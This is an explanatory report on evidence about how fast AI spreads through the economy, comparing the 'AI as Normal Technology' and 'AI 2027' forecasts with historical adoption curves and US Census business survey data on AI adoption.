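# AI adoption, usage and developer revenue as evidence on how fast AI spreads through the economy

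## Two forecasts of how fast AI will spread, and what can be measured

AI diffusion is the process by which people, firms and governments start using AI systems and come to rely on them. Economists have traced the same process for electricity, computers and the internet, and in each case the technology existed for years before it changed how most people worked. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, statistical agencies, pollsters, payment companies and AI developers have published many figures on who uses AI, how often, and what they pay for it. Some forecasters think AI will change the economy over decades, while others think it could become central to the economy within a few years.

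Two publications from April 2025 set out these positions in detail. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare AI with electricity and expect its large effects to take decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI overtakes people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027 and remakes the economy in 2028. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

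### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Much of their argument depends on how they define four terms. They use "invention" to mean developing new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and "innovation" to mean building products from those methods. "Adoption" is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology, and "diffusion" is the wider social process by which adoption rises. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, applies the terms to law. Creating the next language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and convincing large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion. One firm's decision to buy it would be adoption. Diffusion continues after the purchase, as the firm's lawyers hand more of their work to the tool.

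A delay at any of these stages delays the economic effect, and Narayanan and Kapoor find delays at all of them. The longest are in work where mistakes do serious harm. In earlier research, they and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these systems still used simple statistical models that are decades old. A sepsis predictor from Epic, a medical software company, shows the danger of moving faster. It did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been picking up diagnoses that doctors had already made. Regulators of medical devices and other high-risk products impose further limits.

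Safety can explain why AI does not run intensive care units, but it does much less to explain slow uptake in billing departments, which Narayanan and Kapoor need their other arguments to explain. In a 2025 follow-up in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they themselves point out that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk fields. Many doctors who use AI, for example, use it for things like transcribing dictated notes.

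One of these is that firms have to reorganise before they gain much. Factory owners who installed electric motors saw little benefit until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. AI software reaches users far faster than dynamos did, since a developer can release a product to everyone on the same day, but people still need time to change their habits, and organisations need longer.

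The remaining argument is that turning a capable model into a useful product can take a long time. A model that usually succeeds at a task may still fail too often for a business to depend on it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could put them on real roads and learn from the results. Much of a firm's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to learn how AI fits each industry, and sometimes each organisation, separately. Test scores measure little of this. For example, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

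Better models could weaken this last argument fairly directly, since a more reliable model needs less engineering around it, but they do less to weaken the argument about reorganisation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Evidence against their forecast would therefore have to come from how people and firms use AI, rather than from a record-breaking new model.

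### The economic storyline of *AI 2027*

The scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for the leading frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models). In mid-2025 the first AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, go on sale. These early agents are unreliable and struggle to find wide use, though many companies fit them into their work. Coding agents do better and sometimes save programmers days. According to a margin note in the print edition, AI companies' revenue triples over 2025. By late 2026 OpenBrain earns $35 billion a year, the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and the stock market has risen 30% in a year.

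Up to this point, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends. After that, progress speeds up because AI research is automated. In early 2026 OpenBrain's own models make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In January 2027 a new model triples the pace, and by June the company makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. Customers see little of this at first, because OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house. In July 2027 it finally sells a cheap version that outperforms its typical employee. The hiring of new programmers then nearly stops, and start-ups promise to disrupt almost every white-collar profession. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, GDP is "ballooning" by December 2027. In 2028 people lose their jobs while growth is "stratospheric", and by the end of that year new factories produce a million robots a month.

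Institutions are slow in this scenario too. The US Defense Department adopts AI gradually in 2026 because of its bureaucracy and procurement rules, and even in 2028 new medicines move through the drug regulator at a speed the scenario describes as excruciatingly slow. The scenario differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's view on what happens to such obstacles when AI becomes much more capable. In the scenario, superhuman AI designs the products, advises the politicians and plans the factories, in special zones where governments waive the red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles are external to AI systems, so improving a system's design cannot remove them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's response to their essay, calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and will become so capable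 that such limits no longer matter.

No adoption statistic from 2025 or 2026 can settle that directly, since it concerns systems that did not exist when the two sides wrote. The scenario's date, 2027, was the single most likely year in its authors' forecasts, but their medians were later. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said that vague forecasts are more likely to come true but specific ones give people hypotheses to examine.

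In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement of November 2025 by both sets of authors, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues agree that diffusion will stay fairly gradual until "strong AGI" arrives. They define this as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors who signed had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival, and everyone involved thought the world of early 2029 would probably look basically like that of 2025. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, some of the signatories had looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none.

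Slow, steady adoption through 2028 would count against the scenario as written, but it would not contradict its authors' median forecasts. A sudden jump in how much work AI does would be much harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

### Capability, use and economic centrality

People who argue about the speed of AI often treat three claims as one: that AI's capabilities are rising fast, that its use is spreading fast, and that it is becoming central to the economy. Each claim can be true without the next. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models (which reason at length before they answer) to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, according to the AI as Normal Technology newsletter. The gap between capability and use is wider in the fast scenario, where for some months OpenBrain uses its best models only internally. In that scenario, an economist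 relying on business surveys in the spring of 2027 would miss the most important developments.

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records, and the general public. Respondents forecast the US economy, then did so again assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030. Even in the rapid case, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected annual GDP growth of only around 4%, compared with a typical official or private medium-run forecast of 2.0%. Most of the disagreement among experts was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. This is evidence against the common habit of treating a forecast of rapid progress in capabilities as a forecast of rapid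 economic change.

A reasonable and checkable definition of "economically central" is that AI assists with, or has taken over, a quarter of a country's paid work, measured in hours. The fraction is a convention, and a fifth or a third would serve about as well. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of US adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in August 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that this use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. To reach a quarter, that share has to grow between sevenfold and fiftyfold, which is roughly three to six doublings.

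The alternative measures have worse faults. Spending on AI as a share of GDP is easy to calculate, but prices distort it. Most firms spend little on electricity, for example, though few could operate without it. OpenBrain's $35 billion would be just over 0.1% of American GDP even if all its customers were American. Investment can overstate how far AI has spread, because building data centres can make AI a large part of GDP before many firms have found a use for it. The share of business processes that run on AI is a more direct measure, and it includes software that works without an employee present, which a count of workers' hours misses. However, firms do not agree on what counts as one process.

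GDP growth can help check how fast AI is spreading. The estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor quote imply that an hour of work with AI yielded about 25% more than an hour without it. If that gain held, going from almost no AI use to using it in a quarter of work hours would produce a one-time increase of about 6% in labour productivity. If this happened over three years, it would add roughly two percentage points to annual growth, about the difference between the ordinary forecasts and the experts' rapid case. Over twenty years, it would add 0.3 points a year, which would be hard to detect amid recessions and data revisions. AI that replaces workers could raise growth far more. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled a world with fully autonomous AI workers and one in which AI only assists people. Annual growth was 3.8 points higher on average with autonomous workers, a result RAND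 treats as an upper bound.

However, weak GDP growth in the first years of heavy AI use would prove little, because growth figures lag behind adoption. Some of the economists in the survey expected firms to move money from labour to computing first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which summarises the results, notes that this shift would not raise GDP until productivity improved.

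### Breadth, depth and the kinds of evidence

Most headlines about adoption report breadth of use, the share of people or firms that use AI at all. Depth of use is how much each user relies on it. Economists call these the extensive and intensive margins.

Two hypothetical economies each have 1,000 firms of equal size, 200 of which use AI. In the first, those firms use it for 2% of their work hours, to edit emails and summarise occasional meetings. In the second, they use it for 60% of their work hours. A survey of whether firms use AI would give a figure of 20% in both economies, but AI is used in 0.4% of all work hours in the first and 12% in the second, thirty times as much. If every remaining firm in the first economy began using AI as lightly, the share of firms using it would rise from 20% to 100%, but AI would still be used in only 2% of work hours.

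If firms are of similar size, the share of work done with AI is breadth multiplied by depth. One can rise fast while the other stays flat. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the common claim that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. They object that the comparison is based on breadth and ignores both hours of use and the fact that a computer was expensive while a chatbot account could be free. Their objection is sound, but breadth can also understate how fast AI is spreading. Once most firms use AI, breadth has little room left to grow, and a flat adoption rate could conceal a steep rise in depth.

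Statistical agencies do not measure the share of all paid work that AI does. Researchers have to estimate it from partial measures of either how widely AI is used or how much of their work users do with it.

| Evidence | What it counts | Breadth or depth | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government surveys of businesses | Firms that report using AI | Mostly breadth | How much of each firm's work involves AI |
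| Surveys of workers and executives | People who report using AI, sometimes with hours or tasks | Breadth and some depth | Use that respondents forget or do not notice, and AI that runs unattended |
| User counts from developers | Accounts or people active in a week or month | Breadth | Whether the use is for work, and how long it lasts |
| Usage logs | Requests to one developer's models, sorted by task | Depth | Everyone who uses a different product or none |
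| Payment records | Firms that pay for AI, and how much | Breadth, and depth in dollars | Free tools, and AI inside other software |
| Developers' revenue | Money that customers pay a developer | Both, combined in one figure | Who the customers are, and what the work is worth to them |

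## What earlier technologies and the mathematics of adoption suggest

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people remain who might want them. Economists usually describe this with a logistic curve, which gives the share of people or firms that use a technology at time t:

s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. It can be well below 100%, because some people or firms may never have a use for the technology. The midpoint t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, which is also when it grows fastest. The rate r determines how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years, which is ten years if r = 0.44 and nearly thirty if r = 0.15.

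Fitting the curve to data is easier after a small rearrangement. Dividing the share that has adopted by the share that eventually will but hasn't yet gives the odds, s/(K − s). The natural logarithm of the odds follows a straight line:

ln(s / (K − s)) = r(t − t₀)

The line has slope r and crosses zero at t₀. If K is 100%, adoption of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.2, 50% to 0 and 90% to 2.2. A forecaster can plot the log-odds for the years so far, draw a line through them and extend it, but has to choose K first.

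### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

While s is small, K − s is almost equal to K, and the formula reduces to exponential growth, s ≈ K·exp(−r·t₀)·exp(r·t). K and t₀ appear only in the product K·exp(−r·t₀), so a high ceiling with a late midpoint gives nearly the same early figures as a low ceiling with an early midpoint. The table shows three invented curves, with adoption in per cent.

| Curve | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
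|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 30%, r = 0.70, t₀ = 3.83 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 10.8 | 15.9 | 24.6 | 29.6 |
| K = 60%, r = 0.62, t₀ = 5.44 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 10.8 | 17.4 | 35.2 | 56.6 |
| K = 90%, r = 0.60, t₀ = 6.31 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 10.9 | 18.0 | 40.8 | 81.1 |

Through year 3, the curves stay within about 0.2 percentage points of each other. A survey of 5,000 people has a margin of error of almost a point at an adoption rate of 11%, so it could not detect this difference. By year 10, the curves differ by more than 50 points.

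Real figures can also fit curves with different ceilings almost equally well, even at much higher levels of adoption. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, puts the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI at 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% misses its eight quarterly figures by 0.6 points on average, and one with a ceiling of 75% misses them by 0.7. By the end of 2030, the first curve reaches 90% and the second 74%. The same caution applies to the curve in Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, which Epoch AI itself calls naive and which shows about 80% of US businesses paying for AI by 2028.

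The formula also has a fixed ceiling. That is reasonable for a product that changes little, but a 2026 AI agent can do work that a 2023 chatbot could not, so its ceiling may be higher.

### Corn, factories and computers

Zvi Griliches made the logistic curve a standard tool of economics with a 1957 study of hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines. Griliches fitted a separate curve for each state. Iowa's farmers increased the hybrid share of their corn acreage from about 10% to about 90% in roughly four years in the late 1930s. Farmers in the South started later and moved more slowly. Profit explained much of the difference, since seed companies entered the best markets first and farmers switched faster where hybrids raised their earnings more. Breeders also needed time to develop varieties suited to each region. Griliches estimated each state's ceiling by trying different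 values of K until the log-odds fell close to a straight line. This method worked because adoption in many states had already levelled off.

An Iowa farmer could switch to hybrid seed on the same land in one planting season, but electrifying a factory was harder. According to census figures compiled by Atack and Bateman (*Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*), electric motors supplied under 5% of American factory horsepower in 1899, 25% in 1909, 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929. Devine (1983) puts the share at about 78% in 1929, some 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

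Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of electrification rose by about 0.15 a year over those three decades, several times more slowly than for hybrid corn in Iowa. The log-odds for 1899, 1904 and 1909 lie almost exactly on a straight line, but extending that line to 1929 gives 94%, which is too high because growth slowed after 1909. The earlier data showed no sign of this slowdown.

The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 essay, "The Dynamo and the Computer". Owners saw little profit in scrapping steam and water-powered factories that still worked, and the way those factories were built also slowed the change. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that in a steam factory, one massive engine turned a steel drive shaft that ran the length of the building. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing*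 divides the change to electricity into three stages. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the long shafts. Then they grouped machines along shorter shafts, each with its own smaller motor. In the last stage, they gave every machine its own motor, which freed them to arrange the machines in the order of the work.

The large productivity gains from electricity came late. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the surge in American manufacturing productivity to the years after World War I and attributes it to new factories designed around electric power, which needed less fixed capital and produced more per worker. But *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025), which uses records of individual factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, finds that those that electrified raised their productivity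 and output relative to those that did not. An owner could therefore benefit from electricity years before the gains showed up clearly in national statistics.

Personal computers and the internet spread faster than factory motors. The share of working-age Americans using a computer rose from 20% in 1984, three years after IBM released its PC, to 70% in 2003. Internet use was 20% two years after the network opened to commercial traffic and 60% after seven years, but it took about two more decades to reach 90%.

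*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies. This lag measures only how long a technology takes to arrive in a country. A 2018 paper by Comin and Martí Mestieri measured separately how intensively people used a technology once it had arrived. It found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

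American households have also adopted new technologies faster over time, but only after the first 10% of households had them. Epoch AI fitted a trend to consumer technologies and estimated that the time needed to reach 70% of households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. The time needed to reach the first 10% hardly changed. If these trends had continued to 2022, a new technology would take about eight years to reach 10%. Epoch AI estimates from web traffic that ChatGPT's weekly users passed 10% of the US population in just under two years. This compares individuals with households, and the trend leaves out technologies that never reached 70%, but neither problem seems large enough to explain a fourfold difference.

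### Generative AI at the same age

The most careful comparison with earlier technologies is *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). In August and November 2024, the three economists surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online and weighted the answers to match the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. In 1984 that survey asked workers "Do you directly use a computer for your job?", and later versions dropped "directly". The economists copied the later wording to ask "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and also asked about use outside work. They first defined generative AI and gave examples such as ChatGPT. About a quarter of respondents had never heard of it and skipped the remaining questions.

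To line up the curves, they counted years from each technology's first mass-market product, which they dated to August 1981 for the PC (when IBM released its model), April 1995 for the internet and November 2022 for generative AI.

| | Generative AI, year 2 | PC, year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Use for work, share of workers | 27% | 25% |
| Use outside work, share of adults | 34% | 5% |
| Any use, share of adults | about 40% | 20% |

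Generative AI took two years to reach a level of overall use that took the internet about five years and the PC about twelve, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), an earlier summary by the same economists. Almost all of AI's lead over the PC comes from use outside work. At work, use of the two is nearly equal, although AI had been available for one year less at the point of comparison.

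Two other surveys support the AI figures. An online survey using a different panel put overall use at 41% in December 2024. The Pew Research Center, which recruits people by post and includes those without internet access, found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024. Bick and colleagues found 29% later that year.

The starting dates are less certain. The economists chose them partly by asking ChatGPT. They note that three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Counting from that year would make the PC's early spread look slower. Counting AI's start from the 2020 release of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, would make AI's spread look slower instead. AI's 27% adoption at work would then be a year-four figure, compared with 25% for the PC in year three, and its lead at work would disappear. AI would still lead in overall use with either change.

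Later versions of the paper show how close the comparison with the PC is at work. In a revision of October 2025, Bick and colleagues raised their estimate of overall use in late 2024 to 45% and described adoption at work as "as fast as" the PC's. The version published in *Management Science* in 2026, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, has the same headline figures but changes the description to "faster than". Under either description, adoption at work is far less striking than the jump in use at home.

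### The dispute over hours of use

Such comparisons ignore hours of use, so Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that generative AI may even have spread more slowly than the PC. That is possible, but the comparison cannot test it because the 1984 questions covered only whether people used a computer, not for how long.

For AI, the economists did ask how much time people spent using it. Of the people who used it for work in late 2024, 34% had used it every workday in the previous week and 14% had not used it at all that week. On the days they used it, about a third spent an hour or more with it and a fifth spent less than 15 minutes. The economists used such answers to produce a published estimate that 1% to 7% of all US work hours involved AI in late 2024, double the August 2024 estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor quote. That share would have to grow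 about 3.5-fold to 25-fold to reach a quarter of work hours, so the choice of estimate matters nearly as much as a year or two of growth.

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor extend the objection to a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Instagram or Netflix. They point out that social networks are of little use until other people join, and that Netflix required a subscription. The chart also stops too early to show that ChatGPT, by their account, took another year to reach 200 million users. Curious people can try a product within two months, but that is hardly enough time for them to change how they work.

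The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are the wrong measure, because people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it changed retailing. The group considers willingness to pay a better guide and notes that spending on AI is growing quickly. Its objection to hours is fair for some uses, since a single answer can change an important decision, but it is less convincing as a general rule. To take over much of the economy's work, AI has to be involved in a large share of that work, whether or not an employee is watching.

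Both sides also use surveys of doctors as evidence. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that they did so largely without waiting for their hospitals' approval. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which the share using a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. The surveys asked different questions, and neither figure measures how often doctors acted on the answers.

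A stronger reply is that generative AI runs on computers and phones people already own, while early internet users needed a modem and a contract with a provider, and PC users needed a new machine. Bick and colleagues conclude that this low cost could let AI spread faster, but also that equal adoption rates don't imply equal benefits, because people will try a free product for much smaller gains than would persuade them to buy a computer.

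The same advantage applies to upgrades. A firm that has already connected its software to an AI model can often switch to a better one by changing a setting, whereas a factory owner with motors on the old shafts had to buy new equipment to reach the next stage. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many models, moved to the newest one within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access removes one obstacle, but they think it has probably made diffusion only slightly faster.

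Some recent evidence suggests that light use leads to heavier use. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, and that workers whose jobs include tasks well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. The paper suggests that people make a one-time effort to learn the technology and then extend it to new work. If so, the wide but shallow use of 2024 was a reason to expect people to spend more hours using AI later. But individuals are making these gains within their existing jobs, which is roughly the stage factory owners had reached when they attached an electric motor to the old shaft.

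### What the comparison with electricity can bear

The historical series measure different things. The figures for PCs and the internet count people who use them at all, while those for factories give the share of mechanical power that came from electricity, which is closer to a measure of how intensively a technology is used. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the factory figures is the share of work hours that involve it. By that measure, AI has not spread slowly. It had reached somewhere between 1% and 7% of work hours two years after ChatGPT's release, while electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factory power some fifteen years after their first use. The two measures are only roughly comparable, because an hour counts as AI-assisted even if AI contributed very little to it.

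Even the factory figures rose before the economic effect appeared. Electricity already supplied over half of factory power by 1919, when the surge in productivity was only beginning, but that share included motors that turned the old shafts. Much of the delay was therefore the time owners took to rebuild their workplaces around a technology they had already installed.

AI shortens the first part of that delay, because firms don't have to wait for old machinery to wear out before they start. It is much less clear that AI shortens the second part. An insurance company could give every employee a chatbot this month without changing its forms, approval steps or staffing. If it later redesigned claims handling so that AI settled routine cases and employees dealt only with disputes, far more of its work would depend on AI. In a survey that measured only whether companies use AI, it would count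 as a user both before and after the redesign.

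## Government surveys of businesses

Statistical agencies in many countries ask businesses whether they use AI. The US Census Bureau does so every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). In September 2023, when it first asked, 3.7% of businesses said they had used AI. By the start of November 2026 the figure was 25.0%. But the Bureau has changed the question's wording twice, and about a third of the increase came from the first change.

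### How BTOS works

The Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and splits it into six panels of roughly 200,000. It surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business receives the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. The results represent all businesses with employees except farms, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). They exclude self-employed people with no staff.

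*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of about 10% for the surveys that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Each survey still received about 20,000 answers at the end of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve research note (Allen, 2026), so random error is small. At an adoption rate of 18%, the simplest formula gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point, and weighting the answers to match the mix of American businesses widens it somewhat. Even so, one reading in early 2026 was 1.4 points below the one before it, so a change between two surveys is weak evidence that adoption has changed.

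A low response rate could cause a larger error, and collecting more answers from the same kinds of businesses would not fix it. Suppose 25% of the businesses that reply use AI, but only 20% of those that don't reply. If one business in ten replies, the survey would report 25% when the true rate is 20.5%. Nobody knows the size of this bias, or even its direction. Owners who like new technology may be more willing to answer questions about it, or they may be too busy. If the bias stays about the same from one survey to the next, it distorts the estimated level of adoption much more than the trend.

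Respondents can also answer that they do not know, and Allen found that 10% to 11% did so in late 2025. This is most likely in a large firm, where the person filling in the form doesn't know what every department is doing. The published adoption rate is the share of all respondents who answer yes, so every "do not know" from a business that uses AI lowers it.

### The change of wording in November 2025

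At first the Bureau asked whether a business had used "Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. Its examples were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. The Bureau chose a narrow question to capture significant uses. A furniture maker that used AI to spot flaws in timber should have answered yes, but one that only used a chatbot to write emails to suppliers should have answered no.

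On this measure, adoption rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to a blog post by the economist Alex Tabarrok (Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*). Allen calculates that it grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to about 9.6%.

On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions". A furniture maker with a chatbot could now answer yes. In the first results under this wording, 17.3% of businesses answered yes, according to EIG, an American economic policy group.

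When the old and new figures are joined in one chart, adoption appears to rise by 7.7 points in about two months. At the previous year's pace, it would have risen by about 0.7 points, so roughly nine tenths of the jump came from the new question.

Allen found that the effect also varied by industry, with reported adoption rising by 47% in professional services, such as law and accounting, and by 159% in manufacturing. One likely reason is that accountants who use AI to write a client's report are using it to produce the service their firm sells, so many such firms could already answer yes. A manufacturer is more likely to use AI in its offices than on its production line. Researchers therefore can't correct the older figures by multiplying them all by 1.8, because the right multiplier depends on the industry and probably changed as chatbots spread through offices.

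The narrow question had also led to premature conclusions that adoption was declining. In September 2025 Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart showing that adoption among companies with at least 250 employees had fallen from around 14% to 12%. Two months later, The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* estimated from the same survey that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen. But Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, repeated Apollo's analysis a year later and found that adoption among these companies had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October under the new wording.

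### The change to "Super Intelligence"

The second change came about because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Since 19 October, BTOS has asked businesses about their use of "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The Bureau also replaced its examples with more specific ones, including coding, customer service and pricing.

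The change of term appears to have had a much smaller effect. Adoption was 24.6% in the last survey with the old term, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two with the new one. It had been rising by about half a percentage point per survey since July, so without the change it might have reached about 25.1% and then 25.6%.

The share of businesses that don't know whether they use AI also rose. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts it at 13.9%, about three points higher than in late 2025, and stresses that nobody has established a link with the new name. If the businesses behind that increase had answered yes as often as other businesses did, measured adoption would be almost a point higher. That is about the size of the shortfall, though two surveys are too few to support a confident conclusion.

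### Growth since November 2025

The figures below from November 2025 onwards come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The two marked as approximate are calculated from Allen's growth figures.

| Period | What the Bureau asked about | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
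| September 2024 | AI in producing goods or services | about 5.7% |
| September 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | about 9.6% |
| Two weeks to 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| Two weeks to 11 January 2026 | AI in any business function | 18.2% |
| Two weeks to 19 April 2026 | AI in any business function | 19.8% |
| Two weeks to 28 June 2026 | AI in any business function | 21.7% |
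| Two weeks to 23 August 2026 | AI in any business function | 23.2% |
| Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

Adoption rose by 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks to mid-April 2026 and by 4.8 points in the next 24. In May 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* described adoption as hovering between 17% and 20% since December, which was fair at the time but is now out of date.

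An ordinary logistic curve would produce some of this acceleration, but its log-odds would rise at a steady pace. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of adoption rose by about 0.45 in the year to September 2024, by 0.56 in the year to September 2025, and at an annual rate of 0.50 between November 2025 and October 2026. Within that last period, the annual rate rose from about 0.4 to about 0.6, a modest acceleration.

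A pace of 0.5 a year is still quick, about three times the pace at which electric motors spread through American factories, although the factory figures come closer to measuring depth of use.

### Large firms, small firms and the workforce

The share of businesses that use AI mostly reflects use by small businesses. The table combines Willison's averages of the six surveys up to early October 2026 with Allen's figures for the distribution of American firms and jobs by firm size.

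| Employees | Firms using AI | Share of all firms | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 21% to 24%, depending on size | 95% | 26.6% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

Over half of American employees work for the largest firms, but those firms make up less than 1% of all businesses, so they barely affect the headline adoption rate. An employment-weighted rate corrects for this by counting each firm in proportion to its workforce. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI from November 2025 to January 2026, and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

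The employment-weighted rate has almost certainly risen since. Weighting each size group's October rate by its share of jobs gives about 34%. This is probably too low, because it treats a company with 300 employees and one with 300,000 as equally likely to use AI. The Census paper found higher rates when it gave more weight to the biggest companies within each industry.

Larger businesses are also more likely to answer yes simply because they have more workers, even if AI matters no more to their work. If each worker independently had a 5% chance of using AI, a business with four workers would have a 19% chance of containing at least one user, and a business with 250 would be almost certain to. The 32% counts every employee of a business that uses AI, so it is not the share of workers who use AI themselves. If only the marketing department of a bank with 100,000 employees uses AI, all 100,000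 are counted. Surveys of workers and executives, which ask different people different questions, give much higher rates than BTOS.

Businesses with one to four employees don't fit the pattern: 23.3% used AI, slightly more than among those with five to nineteen. Allen notes that younger firms tend to be active users of AI and are also more likely to be small. An owner with two employees can start using a new tool without asking anyone, although the survey can't show how often this happens.

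AI use varies as much by industry as by firm size. In the survey that closed in early May 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector (which includes software and publishing) and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with around 14% in retail. In health care and social assistance, 27.6% of businesses used it in early October, a little above the national rate. Kent Applied found that use was about half as common in nursing homes and other residential care as in outpatient services such as doctors' offices. A doctor's office that uses AI only to transcribe notes still counts as a user, so these figures are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI spreads slowly through the dangerous parts of medicine.

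### What businesses use AI for

From November 2025 to February 2026, the Bureau asked additional questions about how businesses use AI. It listed 15 business functions, such as finance, human resources and customer service, and asked which of them involved AI. Among businesses that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in IT. AI use was least common in distribution, production and sourcing.

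Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of businesses that used AI did so in three functions or fewer. Since 18% of firms used AI, about 8% of American firms used it in four or more. The number of functions is the closest BTOS comes to measuring depth of use, but it is a rough guide, because a business may rely completely on AI in one function, or use it in ten and hardly notice if it stopped working.

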